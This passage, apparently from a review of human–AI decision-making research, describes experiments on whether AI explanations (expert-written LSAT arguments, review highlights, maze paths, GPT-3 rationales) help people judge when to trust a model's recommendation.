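Bansal and colleagues wrote the arguments for wrong options in the same tone as the shortened book explanations and kept them equally brief. The following pair, invented for the Mill Road question, shows what this involves:

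> **For A:** Traffic fell by more than accidents did, so each journey became riskier. Fewer accidents therefore do not show that the road is safer. **For C:** The people who use the road every day know its dangers best. If they feel less safe, the councillor is probably wrong to call it safer.

Neither length nor style reveals which one is right.

The model produced the predictions and confidence scores. People wrote the explanations, although the closing survey called them the AI's. When the model was right, participants saw a condensed version of the book's explanation. On the seven questions it got wrong, they saw a researcher's argument for a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues reused these expert texts in 2026.

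### Three ways to show an explanation

Each participant who received explanations saw them in one of three ways. Suppose the model recommends C for Mill Road and ranks A second.

- **Top answer:** the screen shows only the argument for C.
- **Top two:** the screen shows the arguments for both C and A.
- **Adaptive:** the screen shows the argument for C alone if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and the arguments for both C and A if it is below.

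Reviews have only two possible labels, so showing highlights for the model's top two answers always includes the case for the right one. An LSAT question has four options, and the model may rank the right one third or fourth. Participants would then see two arguments for wrong answers and none for the right one.

The adaptive display depends on how well the model's confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at the model's median confidence, about 89%. In both review tasks, the less confident half of the 50 reviews contained seven of the model's eight mistakes. A second set of highlights was therefore a useful warning: the model was wrong 28% of the time when it appeared and 4% when it did not. But participants could already see the confidence score, which gave them the same information.

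Bansal and colleagues also scaled the confidence scores in the LSAT display so that those of the top two answers added up to 100%. If the model gave C a probability of 45%, A 30%, and the other two options 25% between them, the screen would show 60% for C (45/75). The recommended answer's score therefore cannot fall below 50%, even when the model's probability for that answer does.

### Participants and pay

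Bansal and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They admitted only workers in the United States with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rating of at least 97%. To join the LSAT study, workers first had to answer two screening questions correctly. Only 35% passed and completed the main task, so the participants were probably better at such questions than crowd workers in general.

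The experiment had five groups of about 100 people. One worked alone, one saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and the other three also saw explanations, each in one of the three ways. The recommendation came from an assistant called Marvin and appeared in a separate panel on the right, to discourage people from following it blindly.

Participants earned $0.30 for each correct answer, plus bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. Copying Marvin every time would have given them 13 correct answers, four fewer than the highest bonus required. On average, they spent 16 minutes on the task and earned $6.30.

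### What the AI's help did for accuracy

Seeing the model's recommendation and confidence made people 20.1% more accurate on the LSAT questions, in relative terms, than people working alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the released data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* and put the accuracy of people alone at 58.2%, so the gain was roughly 12 percentage points, to about 70%. This is also higher than the model's 65%, so people and the model together achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better than either alone.

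The 58.2% figure is well below the 67% from the pilot. The researchers had intended the model to be about as accurate as people, but in the main experiment it was nearly seven points more accurate. This made the LSAT study slightly more like the experiments they had criticised than they had planned, though the gap in accuracy was still much smaller than in most of those experiments.

Riedl and Weidmann combined all the groups that had the AI's help and separated the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. Their results imply the following accuracies:

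| LSAT questions | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (13) | 58% | 83% |
| Model wrong (7) | 59% | 44% |
| All (20) | 58.2% | 69.3% |

People working alone did equally well on the questions the model got right and the seven it got wrong, which is a good starting point for teamwork. But with the AI, they did worse on each of those seven questions, by an average of 14.2 points. On the questions the model got right, they improved by an average of 24.7 points. Because the model was right 65% of the time, they gained about 11 points overall (0.65 × 24.7 − 0.35 × 14.2).

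Riedl and Weidmann calculate that people would reach 85.5% accuracy if they judged perfectly when to trust the model, taking its answer whenever it was right and otherwise answering as they do alone. Participants with the AI scored 4.3 points above the model's 65%, closing 21% of the gap between 65% and 85.5%. They varied almost as much in how readily they followed the AI as in how well they judged the questions.

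The complementary performance is uncertain. The team's score of 69.3% on the 20-question test is less than one question above the model's 13 correct answers. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that the team's advantage on other LSAT questions of the same kind would be 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The team might therefore do no better than the model on a different set of questions. The loss on questions that the model gets wrong is more certain, since its interval excludes zero.

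### What the explanations added

None of the three displays made people significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the recommendation and confidence (p = .64 for the argument for the top answer, p = .87 for the adaptive display). Accuracy also did not differ significantly between people who saw one argument and people who saw two (p = .68).

The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, which is plausible for a 20-question test, the difference between the mean scores of two groups of 100 would have a standard error of 18 × √(2/100) ≈ 2.5 points. An experiment of this size would usually detect a true difference of seven points but miss a three-point one.

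Compared with showing confidence alone, showing the argument for the top answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects are not visible in the overall averages. Bansal and colleagues saw the same pattern in the beer reviews, and they note that it fits psychological research in which explanations made listeners agree even when the explanation was wrong. The LSAT finding is based on only seven wrong predictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But one would expect such an effect, since the researchers had written an argument for every option in the same style.

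Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its predicted label were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who may have learned from them to rely on the model less. Participants received feedback after every review, so they could see how often the model was wrong.

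As intended, the adaptive display led people to agree with the model less often when its confidence was low, which is when it was more likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues give two possible reasons why this did not noticeably improve people's accuracy. When the model was confident but wrong, the display gave no warning. When its confidence was low, people had reason to doubt its answer but still had to find the right one themselves.

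### Expert and LIME highlights on reviews

The LSAT experiment had no automatic explanations to compare with the expert ones, so its results cannot show whether the source of an explanation matters. Bansal and colleagues made this comparison with reviews. Participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews with help from a RoBERTa model that got 84% of them right. Some saw highlights from LIME, which estimates how much each word influenced the prediction, and others saw highlights chosen by one of the researchers. Both groups saw the adaptive version.

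LIME was a fair choice for the machine-generated version, since human judges had consistently ranked RoBERTa with LIME highest among several combinations of model and explanation method. For the expert version, one researcher marked a short, convincing passage in support of each label in every review, without investigating what had influenced the model. LIME marked several short phrases and the expert only one longer passage, so the comparison is between formats as well as between a human and a machine.

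Participants preferred the expert highlights to LIME's. On beer reviews, 53% found the expert highlights useful, compared with 38% for LIME, and on book reviews 50% did, compared with 40%. But accuracy did not differ significantly for either beer (p = .19) or books (p = .43). Bansal and colleagues did not plan their analysis of the ratings in advance or test the ratings for significance, so the preference is less certain than the percentages suggest.

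Participants' ratings of the AI's overall help also did not match their accuracy. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw adaptive explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A company that chose between these displays by asking its users would probably choose the explanations, but they would not improve its users' decisions.

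Explanations did not help in the review tasks, even in their simplest form, LIME highlights for the predicted label. On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model was 84% accurate. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the highlights reached 88%. Expert-written arguments and hard questions therefore do not fully explain the lack of a benefit on the LSAT.

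### How participants said they used the AI

After the task, participants described how they had used Marvin's information. Two annotators sorted 409 of these answers from all three tasks. Bansal and colleagues report that 47% of respondents used the recommendation as a starting point, 25% used it to check their own answers, 22% mostly ignored it, and 6% mostly followed it.

LSAT participants used the AI more to check their answers afterwards, perhaps because its recommendation was in a separate panel. Only 11% mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 30% for book reviews. This makes sense, since the model often correctly answered LSAT questions that people found difficult.

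The researchers had hoped people would use explanations to check the AI's reasoning, but few described doing so. One who did wrote that "Marvin focuses on the wrong points at times" and had become cautious about the advice. Among those who mentioned using explanations, 17% of review participants had used them to check the AI's reasoning, but only 2% of LSAT participants had. Across all tasks, only 17 of the 138 people who mentioned using explanations mentioned checking, so the 2% probably represents a single person.

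The answers came from an open question, so people may have checked arguments without mentioning it. The difference is still plausible, because comparing a highlighted phrase with the rest of a review takes a moment, whereas checking an argument about an LSAT question can take as much work as answering the question. Bansal and colleagues offer a similar explanation. For example, people will struggle to find the flaw in the argument for C unless they can solve the Mill Road question themselves, in which case they have little need of the argument.

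About 30% of the review participants who mentioned explanations said they had used the highlights to read faster. LSAT explanations could not help in this way because they only added to the text that participants had to read.

Confidence scores were easier to use. Of the 90 people who mentioned them, 27% said they were likely to distrust Marvin when its confidence fell below a fixed threshold, usually between 80% and 100%. People who saw explanations mentioned confidence as often as people who saw none, which suggests that the explanations had not replaced the scores.

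### Limits and recommendations

Bansal and colleagues list several limits to their findings. They measured only accuracy, although explanations might also save time. They chose tasks that crowd workers could do with little training, so the results may not apply to doctors or other specialists. They did not examine how a user's own expertise affects the value of an explanation. They also tested only two forms of explanation, highlights and short arguments, and other forms might work better.

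Another limit is that participants could see the AI's answer before they had one of their own, and people tend to rely too much on the first answer they see. The separate LSAT panel reduced this problem but did not remove it. Bansal and colleagues suggest asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's, or showing an explanation only when the AI disagrees. Either would encourage independent thought, but people would take longer to decide.

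They mainly recommend that explanations be "informative, instead of just convincing". Many automatic methods are designed to produce the most convincing explanation possible, but a more convincing argument does more harm when the prediction is wrong. An informative explanation would help the user see when to be suspicious. For option C of the Mill Road question, it might include the caveat that C matters only if drivers' feelings are a good guide to the risk of an accident. A reader could then question that assumption without having to discover it first.

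Bansal and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Its explanations showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Medical experts recognised that this could not be right and concluded that the model had learned a misleading pattern from its data. The explanations were useful because they exposed this fault. They also described the model as a whole, whereas each LSAT text gave reasons for a single answer, with no information about how RoBERTa had chosen it.

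They also propose that an AI could argue against its own recommendation, even when the user agrees, or summarise the best evidence for each option without recommending any. The LSAT texts could have been used to test the second idea, because they covered all four options. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, the dissertation that includes this study, Bansal (2021) concludes that current methods may not be enough to help people understand when to rely on an AI. One proposal for future work is to replace fixed explanations with a dialogue in which users can question the AI about its reasons.

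## What a study gains and loses when experts write the explanations

Bansal and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, which let them run an LSAT experiment that the automated methods of 2020 would not have allowed. But their participants read arguments by people who understood the questions, next to the predictions of a model that may have relied on clues in the wording. The results may not apply to machine-written explanations if those differ from the expert-written ones in ways that affect people's decisions.

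### Why researchers write the text themselves

Researchers who study how people use computers often have a hidden person stand in for a machine that does not exist yet. In this approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, participants believe a computer is responding, but the person supplies some or all of its output. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed experiments on AI-assisted decisions and listed 11 in which researchers had made up the model's output. They explain that researchers do this to avoid building a working system and to control the model's accuracy, its types of error and the style of its explanations.

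The LSAT experiment was only partly simulated, because a real model produced the predictions and confidence scores. Lai and colleagues listed three studies with algorithm-generated free-text explanations and only one, the LSAT experiment, with explanations written by experts.

Expert writers also make a negative result easier to interpret. Suppose participants see "being employed applying for job", a real explanation from the CoS-E collection, and make no better decisions. Explanations may not help with this task, or this one may have been impossible to learn from. If the explanation is clear and grammatical and participants still do no better, poor writing is a much less likely cause.

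### What the writer does not know

An expert can explain why option A is the right answer to the Mill Road question but does not know why the model chose it, so the explanation may be correct but not faithful to the model's reasoning. When the model chooses C, the expert has to invent an argument for a wrong answer.

For some tasks, experts could not write good explanations even for correct answers. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that explaining an answer can require a different and often deeper understanding than giving one, so people may not be able to provide valid explanations for every task. Detecting fake hotel reviews is a likely example. People do little better than chance at it, so an expert's explanation of why a review is fake could easily be wrong.

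Lai and colleagues distinguish two uses of AI. In emulation tasks, such as recognising what a picture shows, the model imitates a judgement that people already make well. In discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, the right answer depends on what happens rather than on human judgement, and the model may find patterns that people miss. Experts can write reliable explanations mainly for emulation tasks, where Lai and colleagues expect people to need less help. The LSAT is closer to emulation because people write the questions and decide the answers, but the model's help still made the participants more accurate.

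### People imitate a model's mistakes badly

A skilled writer can defend option C about as fluently as option A. An automated system might instead produce a garbled explanation, such as "C is correct because drivers feel the lane is more accidents", which would give the reader good reason to doubt the answer. Readers of expert-written explanations don't get this kind of warning.

In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) tested how well people can imitate a model that makes mistakes. Ten design students with some experience of machine learning played the part of a smart kitchen worktop that recognises ingredients. They watched a video of 12 ingredients. For each one, they chose either the correct label or one of several kinds of error, and set a confidence score.

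The students mostly chose errors that a person might make, such as flour for oats, and rarely unrelated ones, such as carrots for oats. They also assumed that the machine would make more mistakes on ingredients they didn't know well themselves. For coconut oil, 85% of their labels were errors, compared with about 32% for the other ingredients. One student said they had never used coconut oil and were not sure what it looked like. The students gave higher confidence scores to right answers than to wrong ones, but Jansen and Colombo point out that a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong. The sample was only ten students, but all of them had worked with machine learning before, so inexperience alone does not explain the results.

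The LSAT experiment avoided part of this problem because the model made its own mistakes. But people wrote the arguments for those mistakes, using whatever they thought might tempt a human reader. The model may have chosen the same option for a reason that would tempt nobody. Lai and colleagues advise against simulating an AI unless researchers can show that the simulation is close enough to the model behaviour they want to study, and state its limits.

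### One style and few questions

All the LSAT explanations shared the style of one preparation book. Participants might have responded differently to a more cautious writer or to explanations longer than two sentences. Researchers would need several writers working independently to separate the effect of expert-written explanations from the effect of this style.

Writing also takes time. At 15 minutes each, the 80 LSAT arguments would take 20 hours, and a study with 200 questions would need 200 hours.

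Recruiting more participants does not make up for a small number of questions. Suppose an explanation's effect on accuracy varies from one wrong prediction to the next, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With seven wrong predictions, as in the LSAT experiment, the average effect has a standard error of at least 15/√7 ≈ 5.7 points, however many people take part. With 70 wrong predictions, this minimum falls to 1.8 points.

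### The upper-bound argument

Bansal and colleagues describe their expert-written explanations as "an upper bound on explanation quality". This suggests an argument about explanations that they did not test:

1. Expert-written explanations are at least as good as automated ones in every way that matters.
2. Expert-written explanations did not help people decide.
3. Therefore, automated explanations would not help either.

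Bansal and colleagues do not make this argument, though their result is easy to read as support for the third statement. They had predicted that higher-quality adaptive explanations of reviews would work better. When this prediction failed, they recommended a different kind of explanation instead of a more convincing one.

The second statement is too strong, because the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that short arguments in one style did not help crowd workers much on 20 questions.

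An expert's explanation can be more accurate, clearer and better written than a machine's and still help readers less in judging whether the AI's answer is right, if it looks much the same for right and wrong answers.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let S mean that an explanation looks sound to the reader. Then

P(right | S) = P(S | right)·P(right) / [P(S | right)·P(right) + P(S | wrong)·P(wrong)]

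Suppose the model is right 65% of the time, as it was on the LSAT questions (the other numbers here are invented). If explanations look sound equally often for right and wrong answers, the two P(S) terms cancel, and reading an explanation leaves the chance that the answer is right at 65%.

Now suppose the model gets 65 of 100 answers right, and explanations look sound for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 52 right answers and 14 wrong ones have explanations that look sound, so an answer with a sound-looking explanation is right 79% of the time (52 of 66). Of the 34 answers whose explanations look unsound, 13 are right, or 38%.

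The table adds a third set of explanations, from a clumsy program whose text often looks bad even when the answer is right.

| Explanations | Look sound if the model is right | Look sound if the model is wrong | Chance the model is right if the text looks sound | Chance the model is right if the text looks unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally polished | 95% | 95% | 65% | 65% |
| Worse when the model errs | 80% | 40% | 79% | 38% |
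| Clumsy program | 60% | 30% | 79% | 51% |

The clumsy program is more useful than the polished explanations for deciding when to trust the model. Anyone who graded the explanations one at a time would still prefer the polished ones, because they look sound more often, whether the answer is right or wrong.

This information can improve decisions. Suppose a reader working alone gets 60% of questions right, regardless of whether the model is right or how its explanation looks. If all the explanations are equally polished, the reader does best by copying every answer, which scores 65%. Now suppose the explanations look sound for 80% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, the reader can accept the 66 answers whose explanations look sound, of which 52 are right, and solve the other 34 alone, getting about 20 right. The reader then scores about 72%.

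The first statement can therefore be false, but it may still hold in practice. Automated explanations do not necessarily look worse when the model errs. The model that Camburu and colleagues trained to predict before explaining had learned to write the same way for any label. The expert-written LSAT arguments may also have helped readers detect errors, because an argument for a wrong answer must have a gap, which a skilled reader may find. Researchers could measure this by showing people the 80 arguments without recommendations and asking which look sound.

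The results support the more modest conclusion that if explanations look equally sound whether the model is right or wrong, writing them better will probably not help people tell the difference.

### Why faithfulness may not matter

Researchers can use expert-written text to study how people respond when an AI offers a good argument, instead of how a particular model works. Readers respond to the text they see, so if the argument for C leads more of them to choose C, the finding holds whatever caused the model to recommend C. Researchers relied on the same reasoning in later experiments, where people wrote the arguments that future AI might make.

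Equally polished explanations let a study show what might happen if an AI could argue equally well for any answer. The LSAT participants tended to follow such arguments even when the model was wrong. This is little evidence about the automated methods of 2020, which could not write such arguments, but it is a reason for caution about systems that can.

Faithfulness matters if people are supposed to learn a model's habits. A participant could read 20 good arguments without finding out that the model favours options containing "thereby". A faithful explanation could reveal this and help the participant judge which answers to doubt.

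### Mazes in which every mistake is visible

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also simulated an AI, but they designed its explanations to show when it was wrong. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people in pilot studies. Its explanation was a path from the start to the recommended exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

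The researchers wanted to keep faulty or uninformative explanations from confounding their results. Avoiding this problem was also one benefit of using expert-written text for the LSAT. However, the flaw in an argument for a wrong LSAT answer may be well hidden, while anyone who follows a wrong path through a maze will reach a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants.

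The first study compared highlighted paths with predictions alone in mazes of three sizes. The highlights reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares but made no clear difference at 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. Following the AI's path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help, but in a large maze, following a coloured line is far easier than searching for the way out.

The second study presented the same path as a list of words beside the maze, such as "left, up, right". In the medium and large mazes, people overrelied more with the written path than with the highlighted one. An exploratory analysis found no difference between the written path and no explanation. The words revealed the same mistakes as the highlights, but readers had to find those mistakes by matching each word to a step in the maze.

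The third study made mistakes even easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small and the study was exploratory, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong. In the fourth study, people overrelied on the AI less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

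The last study measured how much participants valued explanations. They could earn up to 100 credits for a maze without an explanation, or accept fewer credits to have one. They gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written explanations.

Bayes' rule explains why effort matters even when every mistake is visible. Suppose readers check a share c of the paths and always notice a wall when they check. If they have found no fault with an answer, the chance that it is right is

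0.8 / [0.8 + 0.2·(1 − c)]

If they check nothing, this is 80%, the same as without an explanation. If they check half of the paths, it is 89%, and if they check all of them, it is 100%. So the diagnostic value of an explanation depends partly on whether people examine it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also argue that the LSAT explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking took too much effort. But an easier format might not have been enough, because a careful reader could be sure of finding the mistake only in the mazes.

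The maze results are therefore evidence against the general claim that explanations do not help, but they do not show that a real system's explanations would help as much. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems do not provide such ideal explanations, and that highlights on text or images, unlike a full path through a maze, give only incomplete information about a model. The maze results show what explanations can achieve when each mistake leaves a visible sign. The LSAT results show the effect of explanations whose writer tried to leave no such sign.

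### Human and machine explanations with the same label

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared human and machine explanations. They first asked 40 online participants, who were not experts, to answer questions about short passages and explain each answer by highlighting the passage or writing an explanation. Of the 82 written explanations, 60 only copied or paraphrased the passage. Six clarified something or contrasted the answer with an alternative, nine defended a wrong answer after a misunderstanding, and seven were irrelevant or incomplete.

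A second group of 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. The kind of explanation varied by participant, but the researchers told everyone that both the answers and the explanations came from an AI.

Unlike the LSAT writers, who knew that they were defending wrong answers, these participants believed their explanations of wrong answers. Pafla and colleagues used only the misunderstandings and left out the poor attempts, although reading the poor attempts had given them reason to check the answers carefully. This improved the quality of the human explanations but removed a natural warning sign.

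Participants judged 95% of the AI's right answers correctly but only 52% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of all judgements that were correct. The highlights and the written explanations accompanied different questions, so results are comparable only within each half of the table.

| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **Questions with highlights** | |
| No highlights | 79.2% |
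| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Machine highlights (conservative LRP) | 72.5% |
| Machine highlights (integrated gradients) | 80.8% |
| **Questions with written explanations** | |
| No explanation | 72.5% |
| Sentences from the passage | 67.5% |
| Human explanations | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT explanations | 67.5% |

Conservative LRP and integrated gradients both trace a model's output back through its network to estimate how much each word contributed. The differences were not significant among highlights (p = .28) or among written explanations (p = .33). Most groups had only 15 people, and Pafla and colleagues say the study was too small to detect or rule out the small effects that explanations typically have.

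People rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, yet the group with integrated gradients made the most correct judgements, though the difference in accuracy might be due to chance. This group also took longer. Pafla and colleagues speculate that people examined the answers more carefully because the highlights from integrated gradients were less helpful. If they are right, this is another way better explanations can lead to worse decisions.

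Participants who trusted the AI more made fewer correct judgements (r = −0.38). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a suspicious person would do well even without being good at spotting mistakes, which makes the correlation less worrying.

ChatGPT was in much the same position as the LSAT writers. It received another model's answers and an instruction to explain why each was correct. It had no information about how that model had reached its answers, and the instruction gave it no reason to express doubt. Replacing a human writer with a machine therefore does not by itself avoid these two problems.

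### Doctors and expert advice labelled as AI

Medical researchers have used a similar method to study whether the apparent source of advice matters. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had human experts prepare advice on eight chest X-rays. They gave it to 265 physicians, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician saw accurate advice for six X-rays and inaccurate advice for two.

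The 138 radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. For the other 127 physicians, who worked in internal or emergency medicine, the label had no significant effect on ratings or diagnoses. Inaccurate advice made both groups less accurate, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with it.

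Expertise made the inaccurate advice easier to recognise. Radiologists rated it a full point lower than accurate advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. The same text can therefore help some readers more than others to tell whether advice is correct, so crowd workers' responses to expert-written LSAT arguments may not be a good guide to how a law-school tutor would respond. Still, many radiologists followed the inaccurate advice. The study also used only eight X-rays, so its results may depend on which cases the researchers chose.

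*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that added a simple form of explanation, markings on some X-rays that showed where the suggested condition was visible. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine were 5.66% more accurate with the markings (p = .042). The 3.41% improvement among radiologists was not significant (p = .12).

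All of the advice in this experiment was correct, so physicians did better the more often they followed it. The markings may have helped them understand the X-rays or simply made the advice more convincing. In the second case, the markings would also have made wrong advice more convincing, as the arguments did in the LSAT experiment. Only an experiment that includes wrong advice can distinguish these two possibilities.

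### Telling participants that an AI wrote the text

Researchers who present human text as AI output deceive their participants. Pafla and colleagues justify this by noting that people often consider AI predictions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones. If participants had known which explanations came from people, their opinions about the source would have influenced their responses to the text. The researchers considered the deception's impact minimal. Afterwards, they told participants whether they had been deceived and asked them to confirm their consent.

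In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a member of the research team secretly played recorded messages in a robotic voice, which led participants to believe that an AI was working on the same moral questions as they were. In one condition, the recordings also included a brief philosophical justification for the AI's supposed choice. The researchers told participants about the simulation at the end.

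The steps that Bansal and colleagues list for the LSAT experiment end with a survey that attributed the human-written arguments to the AI, and they do not include a debriefing. Without one, participants could have come away believing that an AI of 2020 could write clear arguments about LSAT questions. The harm was probably small, but an experiment on when to trust AI should not leave people with a false idea of what AI can do, and a few sentences would be enough to correct it.

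Deception can also spoil the data if participants see through it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), a hidden person posed as an AI in chats with participants. Thirteen participants (10.4%) suspected a human, usually because of a typing mistake or a slow reply, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Interviews in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) suggest that inconsistent behaviour by the hidden person can also confuse participants. The LSAT texts carried less risk of both problems because the researchers had finished them in advance and every participant in a given condition saw the same ones.

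It is unclear how much the label matters. It had no significant effect on diagnoses in the first X-ray experiment. In the second, physicians overall were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI, but the difference was not significant for radiologists or other physicians separately. Researchers should therefore use the same label for every explanation they compare, and they could choose a true one. For example, participants could read that an AI chose the answer and people wrote the arguments for it. Participants would then know the arguments do not reveal how the AI works, which might change how they use them.

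*A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) suggests that deceiving participants may become less necessary as virtual assistants improve and people get used to them, because people may then treat humans and machines more alike. A simpler solution, as language models improve, is to have a model write the explanations, so that researchers can truthfully tell participants that an AI wrote them.

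## 2021–2022: language models begin to write explanations on request

Camburu and colleagues had to collect explanations for 570,000 sentence pairs to train a model that could explain its labels. By 2021, a language model could write an explanation after reading a few dozen examples, without any training on explanations. Researchers then compared these explanations with human-written ones and checked whether a bad explanation was a sign of a wrong answer.

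### A few examples instead of a training set

This change came from few-shot prompting, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested with GPT-3. A language model continues the text it receives, called the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains several solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text by solving it. The paper typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3 could read at once. Few-shot prompting leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, the usual method until then, adjusts the model itself and takes thousands of examples or more.

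To get explanations, the user adds a reason to each example. Here is an invented prompt with a single example, followed by the Mill Road question:

> Question: A café sold fewer ice creams in July than in June. Which fact best explains this?
>
> Answer: It closed for two weeks in July.
>
> Why? A café cannot sell anything while it is closed.
>
> Question: (the Mill Road passage and question)
>
> Answer: Traffic on the road fell by half.
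>
> Why?

The model continues after the last "Why?", most likely with a short reason in the style of the first.

In this prompt the user supplies the answer. If the user leaves it out, the model has to produce both the answer and the reason, which makes the reason a self-explanation. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) tested this on four tasks in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, with 28 to 45 examples in each GPT-3 prompt. Crowd workers judged whether each explanation justified the answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-3's explanations averaged 51 and human ones 76.

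The more accurate model did not always give better explanations. In one task, models had to pick the more nonsensical of two sentences. GPT-3 got 74% right, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on 48 examples got 89%, but crowd workers rated GPT-3's explanations higher (42 against 33). They rated only explanations of correct answers, so the scores don't measure the quality of explanations for wrong ones.

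### GPT-3 against crowd workers

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared GPT-3's explanations with those that crowd workers had written for three collections, CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. CoS-E and ECQA explain the answers to the same set of everyday-knowledge questions, called CommonsenseQA. ECQA is newer, and its writers also had to explain why the other options were wrong. For each collection, the researchers took 250 items and showed three judges each item with its correct answer and two explanations, one human and one by GPT-3.

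The researchers first built the prompts from the crowd workers' own explanations, with 8 to 24 examples in each prompt. They then wrote new explanations for the same 115 examples and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often the judges preferred each side, and the remaining judgements were ties.

| Collection | Examples by crowd workers: GPT-3 preferred | Human preferred | Examples by the researchers: GPT-3 preferred | Human preferred |
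|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% | 20.3% | 78.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 63.6% | 40.7% | 49.6% |

GPT-3's success against CoS-E is weak evidence of its ability to explain, since many explanations in that collection are barely English. For the question about the result of applying for a job, GPT-3 wrote that applying can lead to being employed, "which is a positive outcome". All three judges preferred this to the garbled CoS-E text, although it explains hardly any more. The comparison with ECQA may also overstate the quality of GPT-3's explanations. The judges did not see the wrong options, so the parts of an ECQA explanation that dealt with them probably looked superfluous.

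Better examples improved GPT-3's explanations: with 115 carefully written ones to draw on, the model produced explanations on par with ECQA's and much closer to e-SNLI's than before. Expert writing still mattered, but experts now wrote examples for a model to imitate instead of the text that readers would see. Since a prompt needs a couple of dozen explanations at most, a small amount of expert writing could guide many generated explanations.

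GPT-3's explanation can beat a crowd worker's even when both are poor, so the judges also rated explanations one at a time. GPT-3's were more grammatical than the human ones, but they contained less new information than those in ECQA and e-SNLI and supported the answer less. All three judges accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% for the sentence pairs. At least two of the three accepted 77.9% and 51.0%, respectively.

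Wiegreffe and colleagues then had GPT-3 write four more explanations for each item. At least one explanation was accepted by all three judges for 79.5% of the CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of the sentence pairs. The researchers trained a second model on people's yes-or-no ratings to find these explanations. On CommonsenseQA, it picked one that all three judges accepted for 59.9% of the items, compared with 30.6% when picking at random and 52.0% when picking the explanation GPT-3 had rated most probable.

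One version of the filter received only the explanation, without the question or the answer, and still reached 47.3%. It could not check whether the explanation supported the answer, so some of what makes people accept an explanation is in the wording alone. A system that selects explanations for acceptance will therefore partly select for polished wording.

### Justifying an answer that the model did not choose

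In all of these comparisons, GPT-3 received the correct answer and only had to justify it. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose this setup because they had found it hard, in pilot studies, to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. This was a sensible precaution in a study of writing quality, but it meant that GPT-3, like the people who wrote the LSAT arguments, was arguing for an answer it had been given.

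When Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 answer by itself, it got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions right (guessing would give 20%) and 46% of the sentence pairs (guessing would give 33%). Judges rated its explanations about the same whether or not it would have chosen the correct answer. So roughly half of the explanations were for answers the model would not have given, and readers could not have told which ones. Even a correct explanation justified an answer without reporting the model's reasons. The researchers advised against using such explanations in real applications until this was better understood.

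The experiment included no wrong answers, so it could not measure the explanations' diagnostic value. But it showed that a model's fluent explanation for an answer is poor evidence that the model would have reached that answer itself.

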